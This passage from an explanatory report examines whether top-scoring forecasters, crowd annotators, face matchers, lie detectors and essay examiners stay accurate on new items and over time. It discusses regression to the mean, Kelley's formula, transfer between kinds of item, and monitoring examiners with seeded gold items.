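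Timing can make forecasters look more consistent than their skill warrants. Himmelstein and colleagues found that average accuracy rose steadily over the 12 weeks before a question resolved, as news came in and fewer outcomes remained possible. Someone who always waits until the last week will score well on any set of questions, and so will look persistently more skilled than people who forecast earlier, when the questions were harder. They therefore adjusted for when people made their forecasts.

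Atanasov and Himmelstein also tried item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability together with how difficult and how informative each question is. Across separate sets of questions, the item-response estimates predicted future accuracy slightly worse than direct measures of past accuracy did. Their correlations were 0.30 for the volunteers and 0.53 for the paid workers. Atanasov and Himmelstein had expected the item-response estimates to predict better.

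### Better forecasters or better conditions?

The project put superforecasters in teams with only other superforecasters, with 12 to 16 members each in the final season, and paid for them to attend workshops at universities. *Superforecasters*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Being in a team seems to have helped ordinary forecasters too. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book, says teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. A forecaster who had worked alone could therefore expect a better score after becoming a superforecaster, even with no improvement in ability.

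The project invited all of its top scorers into the elite group, so the evidence on how much of their later accuracy came from skill and how much from the treatment is indirect. The project could have measured this directly by leaving some of them, chosen at random, in ordinary conditions.

In Season 3, all the superforecasters worked in elite teams but had arrived by different routes. Atanasov and colleagues compared 122 of them. Those who had qualified by forecasting alone in the polls had an average Brier score of 0.196 (lower is better). Compared with them, people from ordinary teams scored 0.003 lower and people from the markets 0.005 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Superforecasters returning from the previous season's elite teams scored 0.025 lower, which was significant. On yes-or-no questions, that gap is like the difference between being right 89% and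 91% of the time, with confidence matching accuracy in both cases.

The traders' result is surprising. Ranks were less stable in the markets than in the polls, so luck should have played a larger part in the top traders' success, and they should have lost more of their lead. Atanasov and colleagues had also expected them to do worse because they had to switch from trading to stating probabilities. Perhaps the elite teams evened out the differences, since every member could read the best members' arguments. Or the comparison may have been too small to show a difference. Only 21 of the superforecasters came from the markets, and the margin of error runs from 0.023 better to 0.013 worse than the people who had forecast alone.

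The returning superforecasters may have outperformed the newcomers because they were better forecasters to begin with. They didn't have to qualify again, but people who were losing interest or doing badly could leave, so those who stayed were probably keener and more able. Another possible explanation is that a season in an elite team had improved them, through practice and learning from each other. The original qualifying test doesn't explain their lead, because they had qualified on 85 questions and the newcomers on 114, which should have made the newcomers' selection slightly more reliable. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and both may be partly true.

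The clearest sign that skill persisted without teamwork comes from Season 4, when 122 superforecasters traded individually in a separate market. Most of them (82) had come straight from the ordinary markets. Their market's prices had a Brier score 20% lower than those of a market with 404 ordinary traders. Teamwork can't explain this gap, but experience may explain some of it, because most ordinary forecasters that season were new to the project. Market prices also reflect the whole group, so they don't show how many of the 122 were still exceptional.

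Many top forecasters also stayed on top at Metaculus, where ten of the top 16 in the Quarterly Cup for the third quarter of 2024 were in the top 16 again in the fourth. In a contest with 250 entrants, chance alone would have kept about one. Metaculus (2024) had asked its users to predict the number, and the crowd's forecast was about eight. These results cover only one pair of quarters, and some of the leaders may have stayed on top partly because they kept taking part while others stopped.

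### Bad forecasters are easier to spot than the best

Economists have a much longer record of forecasts, but it offers weaker evidence of lasting skill among the top forecasters. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members predict quantities such as growth and inflation. Someone in such a survey will always have the best record, so they asked how good that record would be if everyone had equal ability.

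The researchers used a bootstrap test to check whether luck could explain the differences between forecasters' records. They reassigned the real forecasts to the forecasters at random, calculated everyone's record, and repeated this many times. Any differences between the records in the shuffled data must be due to luck. The best real forecasters did little better than the best in the shuffled data, but a fairly small group did much worse than bad luck could explain.

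The result for economists is compatible with those from the Good Judgment Project. Professional economists have similar training and look at the same statistics, so their differences in skill may be small, and reliability falls when the people tested are alike. The project took thousands of volunteers, who probably varied much more. The test also can't prove that the economists were equally good. An unexpected recession makes almost everyone wrong at once, and a few decades of quarterly figures may be too little data to detect a modest advantage.

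There is a hint of the same pattern among geopolitical forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events, five times each. The researchers scored them by how close they were to the consensus, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome. On average, these scores correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on questions not used to calculate them, a good result for a test of five or six questions. But the scores distinguished among poor forecasters slightly better than among strong ones. This makes sense for a measure based on agreement, because someone far from the consensus is usually wrong, but an excellent forecaster will sometimes be far from it because they noticed something the others missed.

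Scores based on real outcomes can have the same weakness if the questions are too easy. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a very easy maths problem, which can separate two people of low ability but not a moderately good mathematician from a brilliant one. Many forecasting questions are like this. If an election has a clear favourite, a forecaster who gives the favourite a 30% chance has probably not been following the news. But the careful forecasters will all say around 90%, so the result will be almost no help in identifying the best of them. That requires questions on which good forecasters disagree, and a typical tournament may not have many.

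Himmelstein and colleagues found that measures such as intelligence tests help to predict accuracy when there are few past forecasts, but that past accuracy becomes the better guide as results come in. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, the best combination of reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at only about 0.28, compared with 0.74 for accuracy on other questions. The Forecasting Proficiency Test is meant to improve on such tests by combining reasoning tasks with forecasting questions, so that organisations can look for good forecasters without running a full tournament.

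The evidence that tests work less well among top scorers is limited to one survey of professionals and a slight difference in one small study. Neither followed a group of top scorers into a new season under unchanged conditions. The Good Judgment Project's results show that the top 2% as a group can stay well ahead of the crowd. They give much less reason to believe that the person who came first was better than the one who came fortieth, or that the sixtieth was better than the people who just missed the top 2%.

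## Do top annotators and other selected judges stay accurate?

Crowd workers who label data often do the same job for months, and nobody moves the best of them into elite teams, as the Good Judgment Project did with its forecasters. Their records should therefore make it easier to tell whether accuracy lasts. In the largest set of records, people who kept working stayed accurate on average. Far fewer studies have picked out the top scorers and measured them on new items, and their results are mixed.

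### Nine million annotations

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Kenji Hata and colleagues analysed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers made for a large collection of images. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image. Others wrote questions about images and answered them, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The descriptions took nine months to collect, and the other two tasks took three months each.

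A description or answer counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, and checkers scored a point when they agreed with the majority. To test the majority's verdicts, Hata and colleagues judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. Six months later, new workers rechecked 15,000 items and reached the same verdict on 99.3%.

The table covers people who completed at least 100 tasks. The average change ignores direction, so rises and falls don't cancel out. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

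| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker | Implied correlation between start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points | 0.86 |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points | 0.74 |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points | 0.30 |

Hata and colleagues conclude that workers are extremely stable, and found no significant sign that months of repetitive work had worn them down. Average accuracy barely moved, but an average can stay the same while different people take the top places. This seems to have happened among the checkers, whose task is the most like a rater's. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so typical changes of 3 points were enough to reorder them. With a correlation of 0.30 between early and later accuracy, the top tenth at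 the start would average about 94% at first and about 91% by the end, only 2 points above everyone else.

The high correlation for descriptions may not be good evidence about the best workers either. At the start, workers averaged 98% with a standard deviation of 12 points, which is possible only if a few did far worse than the rest. Much of the correlation probably comes from those few continuing to do poorly.

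Accuracy scores also fail to detect some kinds of poor work. About 7% of the long-term describers and 2% of the question writers settled into repeating phrases so general that they fitted almost any picture, but their work still counted as correct.

### What five tasks can predict

Hata and colleagues then took the question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks and tried to forecast each one's accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks. Predicting the overall average, 87.8%, for everyone gave an average error of 6.9 points. Predicting that each writer would be as accurate as in their first five tasks cut the error to 3.4 points.

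Each task asked for seven questions and answers on each of two images, so five tasks contain about 70 question–answer pairs, which is longer than most of the entrance tests described earlier. Even if nobody's true accuracy changed, luck in the early and late scores would make such a forecast miss by about 3.5 points on average. The actual error was no bigger, so these workers' accuracy can't have changed much.

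After 200 tasks, the simple average was still off by 3.0 points. Chance should have accounted for less than 2 points by then, so some workers' accuracy probably did change. A more flexible model, which allowed for a short learning period, was off by 3.7 points after five tasks but only 1.4 after 200, so much of the change may have been early learning. The 200-task errors are somewhat too low, because for people who stopped soon after their 200th task, the first 200 include some of the tasks being predicted.

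The top scorers' accuracy should still have fallen a little. The question writers' accuracy had a standard deviation between 6 and 9 points, depending on which published figures one uses, so scores on 70 pairs have a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. By Kelley's formula, someone who got 98% on the first five tasks should finish at 95% or 96%. Hata and colleagues didn't follow the top scorers as a group, so nobody knows whether their accuracy fell.

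The people in the forecast were also not typical. All of them had an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier jobs. Of the 2,179 people who wrote questions, only 128 completed 100 tasks, and not all of those reached 200. The forecast therefore leaves out people who quit early, whether they started well or badly. Those people may matter little to an employer, because the 128 who stayed wrote about 70% of the questions, but an employer who gives an entrance test doesn't yet know who will stay.

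### When the pass mark went up

Hata and colleagues tested whether workers had been consistent because they did just enough to get paid. They had 1,134 people check whether captions matched parts of images. Each task had 58 captions, three of which were gold items. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 gold items they got right, and the researchers randomly set the pass mark at either 96% or 70%. Half of the workers could see their rating and the pass mark, while the others learned only whether each task had passed.

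The pass mark made no significant difference to accuracy, with average ratings between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions, but it did affect who kept working. Among the 267 people who could see a 96% pass mark, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it. With a visible pass mark of 70%, almost everyone who fell below it carried on, and they often got back above 96%.

Hata and colleagues take this to mean that workers who can't meet a standard leave instead of improving. That is probably true of many, but a rating based on 30 items also depends a lot on luck. The 96% pass mark allowed only one mistake in 30. Someone with a true accuracy of exactly 96% would make more than one about a third of the time, so some of the 200 were good workers who quit after an unlucky run. The gold items were also deliberately obvious. One paired a description of a tall sailboat with a picture of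 a woman in a white dress. Items like this catch people who aren't paying attention, and a higher pass mark might have more effect on judgements that reward extra thought.

Accuracy looks less steady in other records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) released six million annotations in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, made by 2,413 workers over about six months for the technology company NetEase. In some batches of tasks, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Some of these gaps must come from hard batches, or from workers who answered only a few items in a batch.

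A comparison of ways to combine the labels gives better evidence that workers' accuracy changed over time. Wang and colleagues tried several algorithms that estimate each worker's reliability and give more reliable workers more weight. The best of them got 95.3% of the labels right with one estimate per worker for the whole period, and 96.7% with a new estimate for each batch. Separate estimates for each type of task gave only 95.4%, so differences between task types explain little of the gain. For two of the busiest workers, accuracy in one batch also correlated at over 0.3 with accuracy in the next few, as it would if people had good and bad spells.

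### Twelve out of 200

Judging a summary of an article is harder than checking a caption. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for crowd workers who could judge summaries well, then gave those they selected a different task. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers, all with more than 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%.

In the entrance test, people read three summaries and answered yes or no on six qualities of each, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. Despite their excellent approval records, 62 people failed an attention check. Only 26 made at most one mistake, as judged against the researchers' own answers. Those 26 then took an endurance test, rating how well 40 summaries captured the important points of their articles. The 12 who finished all passed, because finishing was the only requirement.

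All 12 accepted the later task of comparing 120 summaries with reference summaries, and eight finished it within a week. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.534 for the eight, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who hadn't gone through the screening. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit good annotators, reached 0.513.

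A gap that large probably isn't due to luck. It could partly reflect the stamina of the eight who finished, since the unscreened workers each did only about two of the 30 sets of summaries. But when Zhang and colleagues kept only unscreened workers who had completed at least three sets and taken long enough to read them, agreement hardly changed. The screening evidently removed many people who weren't trying or didn't understand the task. It missed at least one of the 12, who submitted most of their endurance ratings in less time than people usually take to read the articles. Without that person, agreement on the endurance test rose from 0.396 to 0.454.

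On 50 questions from the later task, the correlation between the chosen workers' ratings and those of experts was just 0.03. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantially positive or negative. The correlation for the CloudResearch workers was similarly low, at 0.08.

The experts' ratings followed a pattern that others could find, since GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, had a correlation of 0.83 with them on the same questions. The two groups of crowd workers also agreed with each other to a significant degree. They may have shared an understanding of the task that differed from the experts'. If so, choosing raters for their agreement with one another could keep those who make the same mistakes. This risk also applies to labelling preferences between AI answers.

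The entrance test compared people's answers with an expert key, but it had only 18 answers and covered different qualities. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking correctness again during the endurance test.

### Testing annotators while they work

Direct retests of selected annotators seem rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Projects usually test annotators before they start and then monitor them as they work. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, required a kappa of at least 0.65 on an entrance test. All 14 annotators passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. Gold items then made up 2% of their work, and anyone who fell below the standard had to stop, retrain and qualify again.

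This kind of monitoring can remove bad annotators but is a slow way to measure good ones. If 2% of items are gold, an annotator has to label 2,500 comments to complete 50 gold items. Regression to the mean also makes retraining look more effective than it is, because some of the people who fall below the standard were just unlucky.

*Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) had annotators pick out images with matching hairstyles. It used more gold items, hiding them in 10% of the work. The researchers chose the pass marks by comparing very reliable annotators with people who gave deliberately noisy answers. This is a sensible way to catch carelessness, but it may not separate good annotators from the best.

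*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* repeated 5% of its samples to see whether annotators gave the same answer twice. An annotator who consistently misunderstood the task would still do well on this check.

Projects that hide gold items in the work already have the data to compare each annotator's entrance score with their later score on gold items, which would show how far the top scorers fell. A full retest would also need rejected candidates' scores on the same later items.

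### Recognising faces

Research on face identification comes closer to a full test, because it has measured both the people a test would choose and the people it would reject. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) tested 114 students on a simulation of a task that passport officers do. For each of 80 applications, the students compared the applicant's photo with four similar faces and decided whether any of them showed the same person. Half of the applications had a match. The students also took two standard face tests and rated their own face recognition in a questionnaire. A week later, they repeated the passport task with new faces.

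| Measure in the first week | Correlation with the passport task a week later |
|---|---|
| Passport task | 0.60 |
| Face-matching test | 0.46 |
| Face-memory test | 0.41 |
| Questionnaire (sign reversed) | 0.41 |

Performance on the task itself best predicted accuracy. People's ratings of their own ability with faces predicted accuracy about as well as tests of their memory for faces.

The students averaged 70.5% correct on the second passport task. Those with an above-average combined score on the first week's three face tests, including the passport task, averaged 75.3%. The top group, who scored at least one standard deviation above the mean on those tests, averaged 77.9%. Selected students did better mostly because they reported fewer false matches. When there was no match, the students as a whole reported one 20.8% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the top group. The students as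 a whole spotted 74.5% of the real matches, and the top group spotted 78.1%.

Balsdon and colleagues call these gains surprisingly modest, but correlations of this size should produce modest gains. The top ten of 114 people on a test average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.46, they should average only about 0.8 above it on the passport task. Under every selection method, many of the chosen students scored below average the second time. Only one person was in the top ten on all the face tests.

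The face-matching test is reliable, but it is a weaker guide to performance on passport photos. Its reliability, estimated from how consistently people do across its items, is 0.91, so Kelley's formula predicts that top scorers would keep about nine-tenths of their lead on new items of the same kind. A passport office needs them to keep their lead on passport photos, where the correlation of 0.46 applies instead.

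Both standard tests were also too easy to separate the best students, because many scores were close to 100%. Balsdon and colleagues recommend harder tests that resemble the real work. They also found that averaging the answers of three people improved accuracy more than selection did.

Professional teams seem to do much better than the selected students. In earlier studies, specialists in the London police and the Australian Passport Office beat students by 10% to 20%. Balsdon and colleagues point out that specialists may also have had training, experience and more motivation, and that people who suspect they have a talent for faces may seek out such jobs. The gap therefore doesn't show that the specialists' employers had better tests. The same problem arises with superforecasters.

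### Are there wizards of lie detection?

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman believed they had found 29 people who were exceptionally good at spotting lies, whom they called "wizards." In the Los Angeles Times' *Truth ‘wizards’ can tell when someone’s lying* (2004), O'Sullivan said wizards made up 1% of the people she had tested and caught a lie nearly 90% of the time. The Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection* describes a test with videos of ten people, half of whom were lying. Tens of thousands of people took it, and only about 5% did better than chance.

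These percentages are very close to what guessing would produce. A person guessing by coin toss would get at least eight out of ten right 5.5% of the time, and at least nine right 1.1% of the time. In 2007, Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal argued that chance could explain the evidence for wizards, though they allowed that real ones might still be found.

More tests would quickly eliminate most of the lucky guessers. If 20,000 people guessed, about 215 would get at least nine out of ten right. About 12 of those would get at least eight out of ten on a second set of videos, and probably none of the 12 would do it again on a third. With so many candidates, passing two tests is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

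O'Sullivan rejected the criticism. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that she and Ekman thought only a few people with long experience of a particular kind of lie have the skill. In their view, some psychotherapists are good at spotting lies about feelings, and some police officers are good at spotting lies about crimes. This is a reasonable answer to studies of students, who have neither kind of experience. It could also weaken the argument from chance. Lucky guessers should be equally common in every occupation, so luck would be a poor explanation if high scorers kept turning up in the same few jobs.

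Ordinary people show little sign of lasting differences in accuracy. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 117 people judged either 18 or 54 videos and got 55.7% right on average. Their individual scores were unacceptably unreliable, while some of the people in the videos were consistently easier to read than others. Science News reports a large analysis that similarly found that these judgements depend more on the liar than on the judge. But if wizards are only 1% of the population, a sample of 117 would contain about one, too few to have much effect on the whole group's reliability.

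The most direct way to check whether top judges stay accurate is to test them again. Gary Bond (not the Bond of the 2007 critique) did this in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008) with students and law-enforcement staff, using videos of statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both female correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and 90% accurate in the second. Their scores rose, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered them.

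This is hard to explain as luck if he chose the two women on the first assessment alone. But if other people also did well the first time and were dropped for doing worse the second time, the 90% is also partly due to selection, and only another set of videos would fairly measure how good the two women are.

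## Does accuracy carry over to other kinds of items and later months?

Kelley's formula predicts how accurate top raters will be on new items like those in the test, but employers often need them for other kinds of items. They may test annotators on photos of animals and then need labels for plants, or pick forecasters on questions about elections and then ask them about AI. The chosen raters lose the part of their lead that came from luck, as they would on similar items. They also lose some of the rest, because skill at one kind of item is only partly the same as skill at another. Raters' accuracy can also change over the months, which the formula doesn't account for.

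### Extending the formula

Reliability is the correlation between two equivalent tests, so it applies only to items that could just as well have been on the original test. For a different kind of item, the best straight-line prediction is

expected accuracy on the new kind = average on the new kind + r × (spread of true accuracy on the new kind / spread of test scores) × (test score − average test score)

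Here r is the correlation between test scores and true accuracy on the new kind of item, and the spreads are standard deviations. If the new items are the same kind as the old ones, r and the ratio of the spreads both equal the square root of the reliability, so the equation reduces to Kelley's formula.

Luck in the test and the difference between the two skills both lower r. If luck on the test is unrelated to skill at the new items,

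r = √reliability × correlation between true accuracy on the two kinds

In the earlier example, the top tenth of 200 annotators scored 93% on a test with a reliability of 0.44, and could expect 86% on new items of the same kind. Suppose the employer gives them a different kind of item, with the same average and spread of true accuracy, and true accuracy on the two kinds correlates at 0.5. Then r is about 0.33 and the expected accuracy is 83%, so only 3 points of the 13-point lead remain. If the new items are also harder, with an average of 70%, the chosen annotators will get about 73%. Of the 20-point fall, 10 points come from the harder items, 7 from luck and 3 from the change in the kind of item.

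A longer test can't prevent the drop in accuracy when new items require a different skill. Even if the test had an unlimited number of the old items, the top tenth of raters would average only about 84% on the new kind at the original difficulty. A test with 21 gold items of the new kind would choose raters equally well.

In the face-recognition study by Balsdon and colleagues, scores on the face-matching test and the passport task correlated at 0.46. Luck in both scores lowers this correlation. The reliability is 0.91 for the matching test and 0.60 for the passport task (its correlation with itself a week later), so the underlying skills correlate at 0.46 / √(0.91 × 0.60), or about 0.62.

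### Inside and outside a specialty

Before the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock measured this kind of transfer among political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He scored their forecasts on two separate parts of accuracy, calibration and discrimination.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. One who says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

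The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the overall rate of the events. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster says 80% for half of the questions and 20% for the rest. If the events in the first group happen 70% of the time and those in the second happen 30% of the time, then on the two-sided scale the uncertainty is 0.5, the calibration error is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, and the discrimination is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The Brier score is therefore 0.5 + 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.44.

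Atanasov and Himmelstein list Tetlock's correlations:

| Sets of questions compared | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Short-term and long-term | 0.53 | 0.44 |

All four are well above zero, so an expert who forecasts well in one area is likely to do better than average in another. But the advantage should shrink. Experts in the top tenth on calibration inside their specialties score about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean there, and should average only 0.7 above it outside them. The top tenth on discrimination should average about 0.5 above the mean outside their specialties.

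Some of this loss is luck, so the table understates how much of the skill itself carries over. If two sets of questions within a specialty correlated at only 0.6, and two sets outside it did too, a calibration figure of 0.39 would mean that the underlying skills correlate at 0.65.

Calibration carried over slightly better than discrimination in both comparisons, though the differences could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense if calibration is partly a habit, since someone who is too sure about Russia is probably also too sure about Brazil. Telling likely events from unlikely ones depends more on knowing the country.

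Asking experts how relevant their expertise is would be a poor substitute for testing them. In Tetlock's data, experts who rated their expertise as more relevant were barely better calibrated (a correlation of 0.09). Those more in demand as advisers and commentators tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

### Superforecasters on AI questions

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters questions that differed in subject and time span from those that had earned them the title. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with some forecasts reaching decades ahead. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

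Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
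| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result has a two-sided Brier score of 1.91 if treated as a yes-or-no forecast, which is close to the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% would score 1.67, which is also very poor.

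Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

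Superforecasters may generally expect less change than experts do, which could explain both results. They would then look less accurate than experts where technology moves fast and more accurate where it stalls. Expecting little change probably helped them on the Good Judgment Project's questions, many of which were about whether something dramatic would happen within a few months.

The sample is too small to show that superforecasters are generally worse than experts at forecasting AI. All four AI outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones. Experts who volunteer for a tournament on existential risk may also expect faster AI progress than their colleagues. The comparison is between group averages, so it can't show whether the superforecasters who did best on other subjects also did best on AI.

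The superforecasters still showed general skill, since they and the experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and anyone who avoids bold forecasts tends to score well on such questions.

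*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters from the company Hypermind, whom the review calls superforecasters, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the Hypermind forecasts were still too low. Knowledge of the field may have helped the researchers learn from their mistakes.

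Forecasts of AI over a shorter period have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The forecasts for computer-use tasks and a cybersecurity test were too low by about 13 and 20 percentage points. The forecasters weren't chosen for past accuracy, so the survey doesn't test whether choosing them that way would have helped.

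Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, so the tournament can't show whether short-term accuracy carries over to them. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants with the best short-term scores held distinctive views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so picking the most accurate participants would not have favoured either the optimists or the pessimists. More questions will resolve in 2030.

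### From elephants to petunias

A company that has used the same annotators for years may have their scores on many kinds of item. The method in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) selects workers for a new domain by combining their accuracy and number of completed tasks in several earlier domains with their answers to a short test of gold items in the new one. Workers see the right answers after each batch, so the test also trains them.

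The model assumes that workers' accuracies in all the domains jointly follow a bell curve, with a correlation between each pair of domains. It estimates those correlations from the workers' answers and uses them to predict each worker's accuracy in the new domain. With one earlier domain, the prediction is the straight-line formula above. With several, the model weights each domain by how much information it adds to the others.

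The model then allows for learning. After K training items, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(K + 1) − b))

where a is how fast the worker learns and b is how hard the domain is. The logarithm makes early items count for more than later ones. After each round the method drops the half of the workers with the lowest predictions and gives the rest more training.

Sun and colleagues tested this on two groups of volunteers who answered yes-or-no questions about photos. The first group of 27 people had records from questions about elephants, clownfish and planes, and had to recognise petunias. The second group of 35 had records from questions about red foxes and two kinds of flower, and had to recognise Lenten roses. The figures below are the chosen volunteers' accuracy on separate test photos.

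| Way of choosing | Best 7 of 27 (petunias) | Best 9 of 35 (Lenten roses) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of gold items for everyone, keep the top scorers | 76.4% | 95.6% |
| Drop the lower-scoring half after each round | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| Predict from past records by simple regression | 77.1% | 93.6% |
| Drop half each round, using past records | 78.1% | 95.0% |
| The same, with learning added (the full method) | 79.8% | 96.1% |
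| Perfect choice | 91.4% | 100% |

The full method came first both times, but by small margins. It beat the simplest rule by 3.4 points on petunias, which amounts to about seven answers or fewer, since there were seven people with at most 30 test photos each. On Lenten roses it led by half a point. Adding past records to the halving rule gained a point or less. In simulations the full method led the simplest rule by up to 6.5 points, but Sun and colleagues generated the simulated workers from the same kind of model that the method assumes. Its lead also shrank when workers answered more gold items, as expected, because a longer test of the right kind leaves less for other records to add.

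Training made far more difference than the choice of rule. Ten practice questions with answers raised the average accuracy of all 27 people on petunias from 55% to 79%, and of all 35 on Lenten roses from 65% to 85%. The seven people chosen for petunias averaged 79.8%, barely above the average for all 27. Selection may still have helped, since the two figures may come from different photos. Even so, an employer with a similar task should probably try training before building a statistical model.

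The estimated correlations suggest that accuracy doesn't necessarily carry over between items just because they share a subject. Accuracy on Lenten roses correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on English marigolds but at only 0.23 with accuracy on Peruvian lilies, although all three are flowers. Sun and colleagues explain that people recognise marigolds and Lenten roses by the shape of their petals and stamens, and Peruvian lilies by colour. This is plausible, but the estimate of 0.23 comes from only 35 people, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. The estimation also started from random values between 0 and 1, which may have influenced the results.

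### Examiners who become stricter

Many crowd workers stay accurate for months on simple tasks. Essay marking leaves more room for standards to shift. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found that the accuracy of individual examiners marking an English essay varied significantly over time. Novices, experienced examiners and team leaders changed in similar ways, so experience didn't prevent drift.

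Changes in marking strictness can have little effect on scores, even over longer periods. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research that followed strictness from one round of testing to the next. Mathematics marking was stable, and marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay marking became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But opposite changes partly cancel in a student's total, so marking of individual qualities can drift by more than this suggests.

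Exam boards detect drift by mixing answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's normal work. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, calls these gold items "seed items" and reports that they typically make up about 5% of the marking. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds and can't see the agreed marks, so they have no reason to take extra care over the seeds.

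Subtracting the agreed mark from the examiner's mark on each seed gives a series of differences. If they average −1, the examiner is a mark too strict. If they start near zero and fall steadily, the examiner is becoming stricter. If they spread out while the average stays the same, the examiner is becoming more erratic.

*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) explains that exam boards can correct for a consistently strict examiner by adding marks, which is called scaling. This doesn't work if the examiner's strictness changes partway through, because no single correction fits all the scripts. When the exam board WJEC stops an examiner from marking, the examiner must discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark further items before returning to live marking.

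Luck affects estimates of strictness just as it affects accuracy scores. An examiner who looks two marks too strict on ten seeds is probably a little less strict than that, so adding two marks to every script would tend to overcorrect. The order of the scripts also affects these estimates. *Marking consistency over time* describes a finding by Spear (1997) that weaker work gets harsher marks when it follows good work. An examiner can seem to have become stricter after a run of good scripts. Placing the seeds at random among the scripts helps to average out this effect.

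Seeds can show only fairly large changes in one examiner's marking. An examiner who marks 1,000 answers will see about 50 seeds. If the differences between the examiner's marks and the agreed marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, the change in the average difference from the first 25 seeds to the last 25 has a standard error of about 0.4. A shift of one mark would probably show up, but a shift of half a mark could easily be chance.

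### One drop or a continuing slide

Regression to the mean lowers the chosen raters' average accuracy once, between the selection set and the first new items. It should not lower the average again after that, whereas drift continues from one batch to the next.

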